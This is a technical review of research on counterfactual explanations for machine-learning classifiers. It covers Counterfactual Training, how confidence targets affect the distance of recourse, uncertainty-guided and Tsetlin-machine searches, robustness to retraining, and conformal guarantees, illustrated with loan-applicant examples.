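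A linear model provably becomes relatively less sensitive to a protected feature, such as age, if the features in each class have bell-shaped distributions, with the same spread in every class and no correlation between features. At least one feature that people can change must also help to separate the classes. The model can still learn to rely on age through the classification loss, because the protection applies only to the contrastive term.

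### Results on nine datasets

Altmeyer and colleagues tested the method on four artificial two-feature datasets, four tabular datasets about incomes, house prices and credit, and MNIST. They compared small networks trained with the method to the same networks trained conventionally. They protected the first feature in the artificial data, an age variable in the tabular data (the age of the houses in the house-price dataset), and the top and bottom five rows of pixels in MNIST.

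They used ECCCo again to generate the test counterfactuals. They measured implausibility as the average distance to real members of the target class and, separately, as the maximum mean discrepancy (also used in TraCE's autoencoder), which compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the real examples. Cost is the distance from the query. The sensitivity scores estimate how much the protected features contribute to the prediction, relative to the other features. The table gives the changes from conventional training to Counterfactual Training, with "ns" for differences that are not statistically significant.

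| Data | Distance to target class | Discrepancy from target class | Cost with protected features | Sensitivity to protected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable clusters | −26% | −51% | −16% | 30.69 → 0.21 |
| Circles | −59% | −94% | −43% | 19.20 → 6.96 |
| Moons | −20% | −8% (ns) | −5% | 0.66 → 0.54 |
| Overlapping clusters | +2% (ns) | +28% (ns) | −41% | 24.55 → 0.59 |
| Adult | 0% (ns) | −34% | −4% (ns) | 0.74 → 0.48 |
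| House prices | −11% | −63% | −44% | 0.05 → 0.04 |
| Credit card clients | −10% | −50% | +18% | 0.20 → 0.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −25% | −66% | 0.16 → 0.71 |
| MNIST | −6% | +70% (ns) | +35% | 0.35 → 0.17 |

The paper's introduction says implausibility falls "by up to 90%". This refers to the discrepancy on the Circles data, where the averages for both kinds of training round to 0.00. The distance measure gives better evidence of improvement there, since it fell from 2.36 to 0.97. But Circles is artificial and has only two features. On the five real datasets, the distance fell by 0% to 11%.

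The discrepancy is almost useless for MNIST because the similarity it assigns to two images $a$ and $b$, $\exp(-\lVert a-b\rVert_2^2/(2\cdot 0.5^2))$, would be practically zero even for a good counterfactual. The counterfactuals differ from real digits by about 261 in total over 784 pixels, which implies an average straight-line distance of at least 9.3. At that distance the similarity is below $10^{-70}$. This may be why the 70% increase has a standard error of 218 percentage points. By eye, only the new network's counterfactuals are recognisable as digits.

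The paper also reports that, with protected features, the cost of valid counterfactuals fell by 19% on average (18.5% in its table) across all nine datasets. The average fall was 26% on the four artificial datasets and 12% on the five real ones, where costs fell a lot on two and rose on two others. Without protected features, costs rose by 2% on average.

These costs cover only valid counterfactuals, and on some datasets fewer were valid after Counterfactual Training. With protected features, validity fell from 99% to 70% on Adult and from 100% to 74% for credit card clients. If the most difficult cases failed, leaving them out would make the average cost too low. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that their searches stopped after 50 steps and that longer ones would make more counterfactuals valid. The missing cases hardly affect the two largest cost reductions on real data, because validity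 was 100% for house prices and 97% for Give Me Some Credit.

### Accuracy, ablations and computing cost

Accuracy on ordinary test data changed little on most datasets, but it fell substantially on Give Me Some Credit. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the conventional network's accuracy there was inflated because it relied on meaningless associations. They note that small adversarial changes quickly made it fail. But an association that improves predictions on held-out borrowers is useful to the bank, even if it is fragile. So counterfactuals on this dataset required 66% smaller changes, but the network's predictions were worse.

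They also trained networks with either the adversarial or the contrastive term removed. The contrastive term produced most of the improvement in plausibility, and adding the adversarial term helped further on Adult and MNIST. On the two credit datasets, the full method's counterfactuals were no more plausible than those of the partial versions, though its networks resisted attacks best. The version without the adversarial term resembles a joint energy model, and the version without the contrastive term resembles ordinary adversarial training, so these tests also compare the full method with stronger alternatives than conventional training.

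The results also depend on the search method, and plausibility improved less, or even got worse in some cases, when REVISE generated the training counterfactuals. REVISE's counterfactuals look realistic whatever the classifier has learned, so the contrastive term lowers the target class's logit at inputs that resemble real members of that class, which is the opposite of what the training should do.

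Training a convolutional network on MNIST took 30 to 45 minutes with this method, compared with about 15 minutes conventionally. In tests on artificial data, using the method only for the second half of training also gave the desired improvements. A bank might therefore be able to adapt its existing model without retraining from scratch, though the new counterfactuals would explain the adapted model's decisions, not the old model's.

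### Better models or better scores

Part of the improvement could occur without any change in the model's decisions, because adding the same amount to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its class probabilities. The network could therefore reduce the contrastive term by making this amount high near real data and low elsewhere. ECCCo searches for high target logits, so its counterfactuals would become more plausible even though the bank's model would approve and refuse the same applications as before.

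The robustness tests imply that the contrastive term also made the networks' decisions less fragile. Networks trained without the adversarial term still resisted attacks much better than conventional ones, and such attacks succeed only by changing decisions. To find out how much of the gain in plausibility comes from these less fragile decisions, one could run Wachter and colleagues' search on both kinds of network. The search uses only the model's probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit could not affect its results.

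Another problem is that the distance measure favours points in the middle of a class, so a fall of 10% could mean that the counterfactuals have become much more like real cases or only that they have moved towards the middle. Scoring real examples in the same way would give a standard for comparison. A more direct test, used for DISC, would be to train a second classifier on the counterfactuals and measure its accuracy on real data.

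Matching the data more closely would not keep pets out of the model's counterfactuals either. In the invented bank records, most borrowers who repay have pets, so the contrastive term would train the model to include pets in counterfactuals for approval.

### Age and the features that stand in for it

Lower sensitivity to age does not explain the changes in cost. Among the real datasets, cost fell most on Give Me Some Credit, where sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71. On the credit card clients dataset, sensitivity fell to zero but cost rose. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result on Give Me Some Credit, including the influence of the other loss terms. The adversarial term could raise sensitivity to age because its examples never change a protected age, so it discourages the network from reacting to small changes in income or savings but not to small changes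 in age.

A model can also have no sensitivity to age and still favour older people. Suppose that applicants typically started their present job at 22, and that a conventional model's score is

$$s=0.1\,(\text{age}-40)$$

A 25-year-old who has been in her job for three years gets a score of −1.5, or an 18% probability of approval. After Counterfactual Training, the score might be

$$s=0.1\,(\text{years in job}-18)$$

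She gets the same 18%, and so does everyone else who started their job at 22. The model no longer uses age, and in its counterfactual she stays in her job for another 15 years. The bank would count this as a change she can make, but by then she would be 40, the age at which the old model would have approved her.

Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that features people can change may contain much of the same information as a protected feature. Their proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes that features are uncorrelated within each class. The training may make the model rely more on these proxies, since it gives unprotected features more influence. To detect this, the bank would have to change an applicant's age together with everything that usually changes with it, or compare approval rates for younger and older people who are equally likely to repay.

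Protecting both age and years in the job would remove this particular stand-in from the contrastive term, but the bank would have to know which features to protect. The model would also rely more on the remaining features. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that this could be unfair, because education or a different type of employment may be harder for people from disadvantaged groups to obtain.

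## How much distance extra confidence costs

A bank has to choose how confident its model should be about a counterfactual, regardless of how it trains the model. An applicant who aims for 99% confidence has to change more than one who aims for 50%. For logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, an exact formula gives the difference.

### The cost in logistic regression

Logistic regression turns a linear score into a probability $p(x)$, and the *logit* turns the probability back into the score:

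$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x+b)}},\qquad \mathrm{logit}\,p(x)=\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}=w^\top x+b$$

If the query has probability $p_0$, a step $\delta$ that reaches probability $t$ has to raise the score by $\mathrm{logit}\,t-\mathrm{logit}\,p_0$. As with any linear score, the shortest such step points in the direction of $w$, so its length is

$$D(t)=\frac{\mathrm{logit}\,t-\mathrm{logit}\,p_0}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

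If the weight vector has length 1, an applicant who starts at 30% has to move 0.85 units to reach 50%, 2.58 to reach 85% and 5.44 to reach 99%. The table compares her with two other applicants.

| Starting probability | Distance to 50% | Distance to 85% | Distance to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.20 | 1.94 | 4.80 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 2.58 | 5.44 |
| 2% | 3.89 | 5.63 | 8.49 |

Going from 50% to 99% takes the same 4.60 units for all three applicants. For the borderline applicant at 45%, the total distance to 99% is 24 times the distance to 50%, while for the applicant at 2% it is only about twice as long. A bank that demands high confidence therefore adds proportionally much more distance for someone who nearly got the loan than for someone it clearly refused.

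Each further percentage point of confidence also requires a larger move than the last. Going from 50% to 51% takes 0.04 units, going from 98% to 99% takes 0.70, and no finite distance is enough to reach 100%.

Doubling all the weights halves every distance, so an overconfident model, whose scores are too large for the evidence, makes high confidence look easy to reach. Locking features increases the distances, because only the weights of the remaining features count towards $\lVert w\rVert$. If age has a weight of 0.8 and income 0.6, the full weight vector has length 1. For an applicant who can change only her income, the length falls to 0.6, and she has to move 1.67 times as far to reach any given probability.

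Wachter and colleagues suggest a distance that divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation. Under this distance, the shortest route changes only the feature with the largest product of weight and median absolute deviation, and this product replaces $\lVert w\rVert$ in the formula. The curve keeps its shape until that feature reaches a limit, such as the highest salary the applicant could earn.

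### Fixed weights and confidence targets

Many searches don't take a confidence as input. They minimise a weighted sum, as TraCE does, and the confidence depends on how the weights balance. Pawelczyk and colleagues worked out the result for a linear score $f$, a squared penalty for missing the target score $s$, and a weight $\lambda$ on the squared distance:

$$\delta=\frac{s-f(x)}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert^2}\;w$$

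This step covers only a share $\lVert w\rVert^2/(\lambda+\lVert w\rVert^2)$ of the gap between the current score and the target. With $\lVert w\rVert=1$ and $\lambda=1$, it covers half, so an applicant who starts at 30% and aims for 99% gets a counterfactual at 87%. With $\lambda=0.1$ she gets one at 98%, and the result approaches 99% only as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

A search could instead treat the confidence as a constraint and minimise distance among the inputs that meet it. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, explains that many programs use a fixed weight anyway because the constrained problem is often harder to solve and, with a nonlinear model or noisy predictions, there may be no input that meets the constraint exactly. A search that uses a weighted sum always returns an input, but that input may not have the confidence the user wanted.

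The explanation library Alibi combines the two approaches. Seldon's *CF*, the documentation for its basic counterfactual search, lets the user set a target probability $p_t$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, and requires

$$|f_t(x')-p_t|\le\epsilon$$

where $f_t$ is the model's probability for the target class. The program tries weights on distance over a wide range, to find where counterfactuals that meet the constraint exist. It then narrows the range by repeated halving until it has the largest weight that still works. A larger weight holds the counterfactual closer to the query, so this approximates the nearest point with the requested confidence. The default target is 1.0 with a tolerance of 0.05, which means that the program looks for at least 95% unless the user changes it.

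### Why the curve is less regular for other models

For any model, the shortest distance to an input with a probability of *at least* $t$ cannot fall as $t$ rises, because every input that reaches 90% also reaches 80%. In a nonlinear model, though, this distance can stay constant over a range of $t$ or jump suddenly, and there may be no input that reaches the desired confidence.

A decision tree does all of these. It sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives everyone in the same final group the same probability. Suppose a tree gives 30% to applicants who earn under £40,000, 70% to those who earn at least £40,000 but less than £60,000, and 90% to those who earn £60,000 or more. Someone on £30,000 needs to earn £10,000 more to reach any confidence above 30% and up to 70%. Anything above 70% and up to 90% takes £30,000 more, and no income gives more than 90%.

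Sokol and colleagues also discuss trees in their work on uncertainty, first published as *All You Need for Counterfactual Explainability Is Principled and Reliable Estimate* (Sokol and Hüllermeier, 2025). The uncertainty of a tree's prediction depends on how the tree divides the inputs and on how many training examples of each class fall into each part. A part containing only five past borrowers, all of whom repaid, could get a repayment probability of 100%. If that part were near the query, the curve would show near-certainty a very short distance away.

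Asking for more confidence can also change the direction of the best step. In logistic regression, the straight route to 99% passes through the nearest point at 50%, so someone who has reached 50% can continue in the same direction. In a nonlinear model, continuing past the nearest part of the boundary may never reach high confidence. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) points out that crossing a nearby boundary can lead into a region with few examples of the target class, so it considers the distance to the boundary together with the local support from the target class. For example, an applicant might reach 55% by closing a credit card but be unable to get past 60% with more changes of that kind. If the route to 90% requires a higher income and leaves the card open, she should know that before closing the card if she wants 90%.

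### An objective with two stages

Sokol and Hüllermeier's original paper argued for counterfactuals based on uncertainty but had no experiments. The revised version, written with Thies, adds a search that treats aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. At each step, the search draws a set $B$ of random points from a small ball around the current candidate $x'$. It adds up their epistemic uncertainties to get $EU_B$ and their aleatoric uncertainties to get $AU_B$. While the target's probability is below 0.5, it maximises

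$$\ln p(y'\mid x')-\lambda_1 e^{EU_B}$$

and from 0.5 upwards it maximises

$$\ln p(y'\mid x')-\lambda_1 e^{EU_B}-\lambda_2 e^{AU_B}-\lambda_2\bigl(\lVert x-x'\rVert_1+\lVert x-x'\rVert_2\bigr)$$

The search ends when the probability reaches a level the user has chosen or the steps run out.

Splitting the objective in two makes sense because aleatoric uncertainty is usually high around the decision boundary, so penalizing it from the start could keep the search from crossing. The objective penalizes epistemic uncertainty throughout to keep the search near real data.

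Using the neighbourhood guards against choosing a candidate whose uncertainty is low only at one exact point. Suppose two candidates have equally low uncertainty, but one lies in the middle of a well-known region and the other at its edge. Some of the edge candidate's neighbours fall outside the region and raise its $EU_B$, so the search favours the one in the middle. The exponentials prevent $\ln p$, which is very negative early in the search, from swamping the other terms.

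The version without distance drops the final term and adds $\lambda_2 e^{AU_{\max}}$ in both stages, where $AU_{\max}$ is the highest aleatoric uncertainty among the sampled neighbours. This term rewards having at least one neighbour where the classes overlap. Sokol and colleagues use it as a stand-in for closeness, since a counterfactual near the query should lie just past the boundary.

The distance penalty can keep the candidate from moving far past the decision boundary. In logistic regression with $\lVert w\rVert=1$, the pull from $\ln p$ has strength $1-p$, which is 0.5 at the boundary and shrinks as $p$ rises. If the distance term pulls back with strength greater than 0.5, the candidate returns below $p=0.5$, where the distance term no longer applies, and then moves forward again. It hovers around the boundary until the steps run out. If the distance term is weaker, the candidate settles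 at the confidence where the two pulls are equal.

### Results on nine datasets

Sokol and colleagues tested both versions on nine common tabular datasets, using only the continuous features. Their main classifier was an ensemble of 20 networks trained with DARE, a method that regularises the weights to improve uncertainty estimates. They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, averaging over the features, and halving the result.

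Their "validity" score is one minus the target's probability, so it measures what is here called confidence. The table converts it back.

| Data | Confidence, uncertainty only | Confidence, with distance | Distance from query, uncertainty only | Distance from query, with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.95 | 0.82 | 169.8 | 2.1 |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.99 | 782.3 | 755.0 |
| Churn | 1.00 | 0.69 | 17.8 | 2.3 |
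| COMPAS | 0.99 | 0.56 | 20.7 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 0.98 | 0.60 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| FICO | 0.98 | 0.66 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Home | 0.99 | 0.77 | 191.3 | 3.7 |
| Housing | 0.97 | 0.66 | 33.6 | 6.1 |
| Titanic | 0.99 | 0.51 | 58.4 | 3.8 |

Adding the distance term lowered average confidence from 98% to 69%, and on Titanic the counterfactuals were barely valid on average, but they stayed much closer to the query. Without the term, counterfactuals moved more than five times as far on the median dataset and more than fifty times as far on two datasets. For comparison, in a logistic regression starting at 30% confidence, a counterfactual would have to move 2.9 times as far to reach 98% as to reach 69%.

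These ratios overstate how much distance extra confidence requires, because the version without a distance term doesn't search for the nearest counterfactual. On the breast-cancer data, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), an older method that Sokol and colleagues ran for comparison, reached 95% confidence on the same ensemble at a distance of 2.4. Both of their own versions produced counterfactuals more than 300 times as far away, with confidence only a few percentage points higher.

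Sokol and colleagues also measured plausibility, as the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest real record. On breast cancer, this distance was about 780 for the uncertainty-only version and 754 with the distance term added. They attribute the uncertainty-only version's poor plausibility to the metric's reliance on distance. This is partly fair, because a feature that hardly varies can greatly inflate the distance. But FACE, a method that takes its counterfactuals from the training data, found real records of the target class about 2 units from the queries. An ensemble that is 97% sure about a record hundreds of units from any real one is extrapolating, so its low uncertainty is not evidence that such a patient could exist.

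On the other eight datasets, the distance term brought the counterfactuals much closer to real records, for example from 190 to 1.6 on Home. It also made the results more stable on those eight, meaning similar queries got more similar counterfactuals. (The tables mark higher stability scores as better, but under the published formula lower scores are better.) The distance term did little for sparsity. Both versions changed more than half of the features on every dataset except Churn, probably because a gradient step moves every feature slightly and the sparsity score counts any change, however small.

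The last score, discriminativeness, tests whether the counterfactual clearly belongs to its class. It is the fraction of real examples near the query that are classified correctly when each is given the class of the query or the counterfactual, whichever is closer. The version without distance averaged 0.76 and the version with distance averaged 0.72, but each did better on some datasets.

### Does penalising epistemic uncertainty help?

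Sokol and colleagues also tested their definitions one at a time. One search only maximised the target's probability, and another also required epistemic uncertainty near zero. They conclude from the combined results that the explicit requirement gives more plausible counterfactuals, but their full table gives weaker support for this. The requirement brought counterfactuals closer to real records on three of the nine datasets and moved them farther away on six. The largest improvement was on Titanic, where the distance to the nearest record fell from 64 to 5, but confidence also fell from almost 100% to 56%. Much of that improvement may come from the search stopping near the decision boundary.

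Sokol and colleagues also tried to define closeness through uncertainty, by searching for a point with a high target probability and high total uncertainty. This failed badly, with an average distance of almost 29,000 on the breast-cancer data. Points in regions without data are uncertain too, not just those slightly past the boundary, so uncertainty doesn't measure how far a point is from the query. They accept that distance has to be measured separately.

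The type of ensemble also mattered. In an ordinary deep ensemble, the networks agreed so closely that epistemic uncertainty was almost zero, and most definitions produced nearly the same counterfactuals. An adversarially trained ensemble, like that of Schut and colleagues, also gave low epistemic uncertainty. With such an ensemble, changing $\lambda_1$ would have little effect.

The comparison with earlier searches guided by uncertainty is limited. It includes only CLUE, which produced results on just one of the nine datasets with the main ensemble.

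### TRUST lets the user name the confidence

In *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, or TRUST, Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) make the desired confidence the starting point. Lenders and insurers often apply cut-offs well above 50%, so a counterfactual at 52% may not get anyone a loan. Their search solves

$$\min_{x'}\;d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad |M(x')-\tau|\le\epsilon$$

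where $M$ is the model's probability for the favourable class, $\tau$ is the confidence the user wants and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance, which they set to 0.1.

TRUST is not the first counterfactual search to let the user set confidence as a constraint, although it is presented that way. Schut and colleagues (2021) let the user choose a minimum confidence, and their algorithm can report failure if it doesn't reach that level. Their search has no explicit distance term, but Alibi's combines a distance term with the same constraint as TRUST. The *counterfactuals* package (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2023) accepts a range of desired probabilities.

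The new part of TRUST is its model, a probabilistic version of the *Tsetlin machine*. A Tsetlin machine classifies inputs with logical rules, each of which votes for or against a class if all its conditions hold. In the probabilistic version, each condition has a learned probability of being part of its rule. The program draws the rules at random many times and averages the predictions.

This structure can explain where extra confidence comes from. For example, the model does not expect a 56-year-old breast-cancer patient with nine affected lymph nodes to survive five years. The counterfactual has four affected nodes at a target confidence of 0.50 and two at 0.85. Both satisfy a rule that favours survival for patients aged 73 or under with at most four affected nodes. However, the rule's limit has a probability of about 0.225 of tightening from four nodes to three, in which case only the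 two-node counterfactual still satisfies it. This shows the user why the second counterfactual has higher confidence, which a list of changed features would not. It does not give the patient usable advice, because nobody can choose to have fewer affected nodes.

The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses promising inputs based on those it has already tried. It needs no gradients, so it can be used with rule-based models, which don't provide them. Each search tries 300 inputs and aims to reduce both the distance and the gap between the model's probability and $\tau$. On the smaller datasets, ten repeats for one query took about a minute on a laptop.

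Abeyrathna and colleagues prove that such a search eventually finds the closest counterfactual if the model's probability changes continuously with its input. Their model doesn't meet this condition. It converts each feature into yes-or-no answers, such as whether age is at most 73, so its probability stays constant between thresholds and can jump at them. Averaging over random rules allows many different probabilities but doesn't remove the jumps, so there may be no input whose predicted probability is near $\tau$.

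### What TRUST's table shows

Abeyrathna and colleagues tested TRUST on two artificial datasets, on Iris (measurements of flowers) and on the Haberman data on survival after breast-cancer surgery. They explained ten queries per dataset and repeated each TRUST search ten times. They compared TRUST with Wachter and colleagues' search and with Growing Spheres, which tries points at increasing distances from the query. Each entry gives the average confidence, then the average straight-line distance with every feature scaled from 0 to 1.

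| Data | Wachter and colleagues | Growing Spheres | TRUST, target 0.50 | TRUST, target 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 features | 0.56 at 0.37 | 0.52 at 0.37 | 0.45 at 0.30 | 0.81 at 0.37 |
| Artificial, 5 features | 0.54 at 0.37 | 0.59 at 0.29 | 0.51 at 0.38 | 0.81 at 0.37 |
| Iris | 0.77 at 0.47 | 0.58 at 0.40 | 0.42 at 0.37 | 0.78 at 0.51 |
| Haberman | 0.50 at 0.35 | 0.50 at 0.32 | 0.88 at 0.28 | 0.92 at 0.10 |

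On the first artificial dataset, TRUST with a target of 0.85 reached much higher confidence than the older searches at the same distance. This is weak evidence about the search itself, because the older methods ran on a neural network and TRUST ran on a Tsetlin machine. The two models can have different decision boundaries, and confidence can rise faster away from the boundary in one than in the other. A fair test would run all the searches on the same model.

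Comparing TRUST's two targets avoids this problem. Raising the target from 0.50 to 0.85 increased the distance by 22% on the first artificial dataset and by 39% on Iris, and made almost no difference on the second artificial dataset. These modest increases would fit the logistic formula if the queries started deep inside the unfavourable class, where extra confidence adds relatively little distance. Ten queries per dataset and two targets are too few to establish the shape of a curve.

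On Haberman, searches that aimed for a confidence of 0.50 went almost three times as far as those that aimed for 0.85, the reverse of what would be expected. The searches for 0.50 also returned an average confidence of 0.88, far outside the permitted range of 0.40 to 0.60, yet Abeyrathna and colleagues report a success rate of 100%. They present the nearby counterfactuals at 0.92 as a strength of the method and do not explain the result for 0.50.

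The two-sided constraint probably explains this. If the model's probability jumps from below 0.5 to around 0.9 near these queries, there may be few or no inputs close to 0.50. A search that tries to reduce the gap to 0.50 would then favor an input at 0.88 over one at 0.92, even if reaching it meant moving farther from the query.

The same constraint also means that many of the counterfactuals aimed at 0.50 did not change the decision, as the averages of 0.45 and 0.42 show. The tolerance allows values as low as 0.40, and minimising distance favours values near that limit because the search approaches the target from below. So a target of 0.50 does not reproduce the ordinary search for a changed decision, although Abeyrathna and colleagues say it does. A lender with a cut-off of 85% would have a similar problem, since Iris searches aimed at 0.85 returned 0.78 on average.

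Requiring $M(x')\ge\tau$ would fix both faults. The search would never reject a closer counterfactual for being too confident, and if it found the nearest point that meets the requirement, raising the target would never shorten the distance.

### Showing people the choice

Someone who has to choose a confidence level needs to know what each level costs. Suppose the bank uses logistic regression, income is the only thing the refused applicant can change, and her score rises from −1 at £30,000 to 0 at £45,000. The bank could show her this:

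| Model's confidence | Income needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | £45,000 |
| 70% | £57,700 |
| 85% | £71,000 |
| 90% | £78,000 |
| 99% | £113,900 |

The applicant can see that she might be able to make the changes needed for 70% confidence, but not those needed for 99%. If several features can change, each row would hold a different application, and she might prefer one that requires slightly more change overall but keeps her job the same.

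Software can already produce such a list for most models. MOC (multi-objective counterfactuals), a method in Dandl and colleagues' package, starts with a set of candidate inputs and repeatedly combines and alters them. It scores each candidate on four things: how far its prediction lies from the desired range, its distance from the query, the number of changed features, and its distance from real data. It then returns every candidate for which no other is at least as good on all four scores and better on at least one. The user can choose among these without setting weights in advance. To get the whole curve, she would have to set the desired probability to exactly 1. If she entered a range from 0.5 to 1, every valid candidate would get a perfect first score, and the search would not favor more confident ones.

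More information can also make an explanation harder to use. Sokol and colleagues suggest showing uncertainty details only on request, or letting people explore alternatives in a dialogue and decide which trade-offs they accept. Neither they nor Abeyrathna and colleagues tested such a display with users.

Each percentage is the model's estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay, not her chance of getting the loan. If the bank approves everyone above 50%, an application at 51% is as certain to be approved as one at 99%. If the cut-off is 85%, she needs the row for 85%, even if the model's estimate is inaccurate. Approval depends only on whether the estimate is above the cut-off, which the bank could simply tell her.

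Calibration matters if she or the bank treats the model's figure as the real chance of repayment. Suppose the model is overconfident and its scores are twice as large as they should be. Of the applicants it gives 85%, only 70% repay, and of those it gives 99%, 91% repay. To have a real 85% chance, she would need the row where the model gives 97%, which means an income of £97,000 instead of £71,000. Measured from the 50% point, the table shows only half the income increase she needs. If the model were underconfident, the table would overstate the increase.

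Abeyrathna and colleagues acknowledge that confidence targets mean less when a model is poorly calibrated. They describe the Tsetlin machine's probabilities as calibrated but report no calibration error. That measurement would be especially useful for the Haberman result. They note that the two classes overlap substantially in those data, so a confidence of 92% so close to the queries would be surprising.

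The bank could correct the model in this example by temperature scaling, dividing every score by two. The counterfactuals would stay the same and only their confidences would change, so £71,000 would now correspond to 70%. But the correction would be based on the bank's past borrowers. If none of them earned more than £60,000, every row with a confidence above 73% in the original table would be an extrapolation.

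## Whether confident counterfactuals survive noise and retraining

Suppose the refused applicant follows the bank's advice and sets out to earn £45,000. A year later, the bank may refuse her again if she earns only £44,000, or if she earns £45,000 but the bank has retrained its model on newer records.

Aiming for higher confidence protects her well against small misses. Suppose the bank approves everyone above 50%, and her final income follows a bell curve around her goal with a standard deviation of £3,000. If she aims for £45,000, she fails half the time. In the logistic example, aiming for 60% means an income of about £51,100, and she then fails about 2% of the time. At 70% she almost never fails, so aiming for 99% adds very little protection against misses of this size.

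Retraining can change which features a model uses as well as its cut-off. Suppose income and savings rise together in the bank's records, so a model that uses only income and one that uses only savings predict repayment equally well. If the applicant raises only her income until the income model is 99% confident, the savings model's output will not change. A retrained model may therefore reject a counterfactual that the original model accepted with high confidence.

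### Equally good models

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, studied this problem with two kinds of counterfactual. A *sparse* counterfactual is the nearest valid point, and a *data-supported* one is the nearest valid point in a region where real data occur. Under one fixed model, the data-supported counterfactual is at least as far from the original input as the sparse one, because it must meet an extra requirement.

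They also state that the distance to the counterfactual at most doubles if a perfect generator of realistic cases is available. But the search they give for this result does not require the counterfactual to be valid. With that requirement, the limit does not hold, because the nearest realistic application across the decision boundary may be ten times as far from the applicant as the boundary itself.

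The experiments used two credit datasets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC. Counterfactuals generated for one model were checked on others whose error rates were within five percentage points of the first model's. The data-supported counterfactuals came from a latent-space search, and the sparse ones came from two methods that minimise distance. The data-supported counterfactuals required larger changes to the input, but they stayed valid more often on almost every other model. The exception was on HELOC, when counterfactuals generated for a random forest were checked on a linear model.

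Late payments help explain the difference. Most people the model correctly approved had paid on time, and the data-supported counterfactuals reproduced this pattern. One of the sparse methods often left a record of late payments unchanged and made a smaller change to another feature. A new model that gives more weight to late payments would refuse applicants who made that change.

Data support was not always enough to keep counterfactuals valid under a new model. When the counterfactuals for HELOC came from a linear model and the new model was a random forest, at most about 15% of any method's counterfactuals remained valid.

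### From high confidence to a guarantee

These results are averages, and they promise nothing about a particular counterfactual. Dutta and colleagues (2022) proposed a score for individual ones, which Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, describe. It adds random noise to the counterfactual many times, runs the current model on each result, and computes

$$\text{stability}=\text{mean target probability}-\text{standard deviation}$$

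Suppose one counterfactual has a confidence of 99%, but half of its noisy copies get 99% and the other half 20%. Its score is the mean of the copies' confidences minus their standard deviation, or 0.595 − 0.395 = 0.20. Another counterfactual has a confidence of 90%, and its copies get 85% or 95% equally often, so it scores 0.85. RobX, which uses this score, moves a low-scoring counterfactual towards a nearby training example of the target class whose score passes a chosen threshold. The score directly measures how well a counterfactual holds up when someone acts on it imprecisely, but it is only a proxy for how well it survives retraining, because it is computed from the current model alone.

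A more direct approach is to test the counterfactual on many plausible models. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) requires a chosen share of retrained models to predict the target class, and estimates that share by averaging their probabilities. The average alone can misstate the share. If ten models average 70%, all ten may give 70% and predict approval, or seven may give 100% and three 0%, in which case only seven predict approval.

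Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, therefore look for a high average and a low variance. They share with Hamman and colleagues (2023) the intuition that a counterfactual deep inside the target class should survive small shifts in the boundary. Their method, PSCE, uses a Bayesian network and requires the average target probability to be at least $1-\delta$. If new data change the distribution over the network's weights from $P_1$ to $P_2$, they prove that the new average is at least

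$$(1-\delta)-2\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_2\,\Vert\,P_1)}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The variance requirement plays no part in this theorem.

With $\delta=0.05$, the guaranteed probability stays above 50% only while the divergence is below about 0.10. Duell and Fan checked five updates that each added 1% of a breast-cancer dataset, with divergences between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and the bound held every time. Larger updates quickly make the bound uninformative. For example, if a network has 1,000 independent, normally distributed weights and the mean of each shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, the divergence is 5 and the bound falls below zero. The bank also cannot know the divergence when it gives the advice, because the new data do not exist yet.

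### Conformal prediction and the search problem

*CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) offers a guarantee about true outcomes, assuming the model stays fixed. The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, which ECCCo uses as a penalty and CONFEX uses as a strict requirement.

The 90% guarantee for conformal prediction sets holds however bad the model is, but only if a new applicant is *exchangeable* with the past borrowers whose scores set the cut-off, meaning that all orderings of the group are equally probable. A person's score is higher the less likely the model thought their true outcome. With 99 past borrowers, the cut-off is their 90th lowest score. The applicant's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 people, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off.

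The simplest version, CONFEX-Naive, finds the nearest point whose set contains only the target class. In a two-class network, the score of a class is the other class's logit minus its own. With a cut-off of $q$, the set contains only the target class only if the target's logit leads by at least $|q|$. A cut-off of 1.5, for example, requires a confidence of at least 82%. CONFEX-Naive therefore applies an ordinary confidence threshold, set using held-out data.

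A counterfactual is not exchangeable with past borrowers, because the search selects it based on the model's output. The guarantee allows errors for 10% of people, and those errors may all fall in one unusual region. If the search leads to that region, every prediction set there could be wrong.

### Local cut-offs in CONFEX

Earlier work proved that the 90% cannot be guaranteed at every possible input for continuous features without further assumptions, so Bilkhoo and colleagues require only *local coverage*, meaning that the 90% holds on average within a neighbourhood. CONFEX-LCP computes the cut-off from only those held-out examples within a distance $h$, the *bandwidth*, of the candidate. It also counts one imaginary example with an infinite score, so a finite cut-off needs at least nine real neighbours at the 90% level and 99 at the 99% level. A candidate with too few neighbours, such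 as one with an income of ten million pounds, cannot qualify, however confident the network is.

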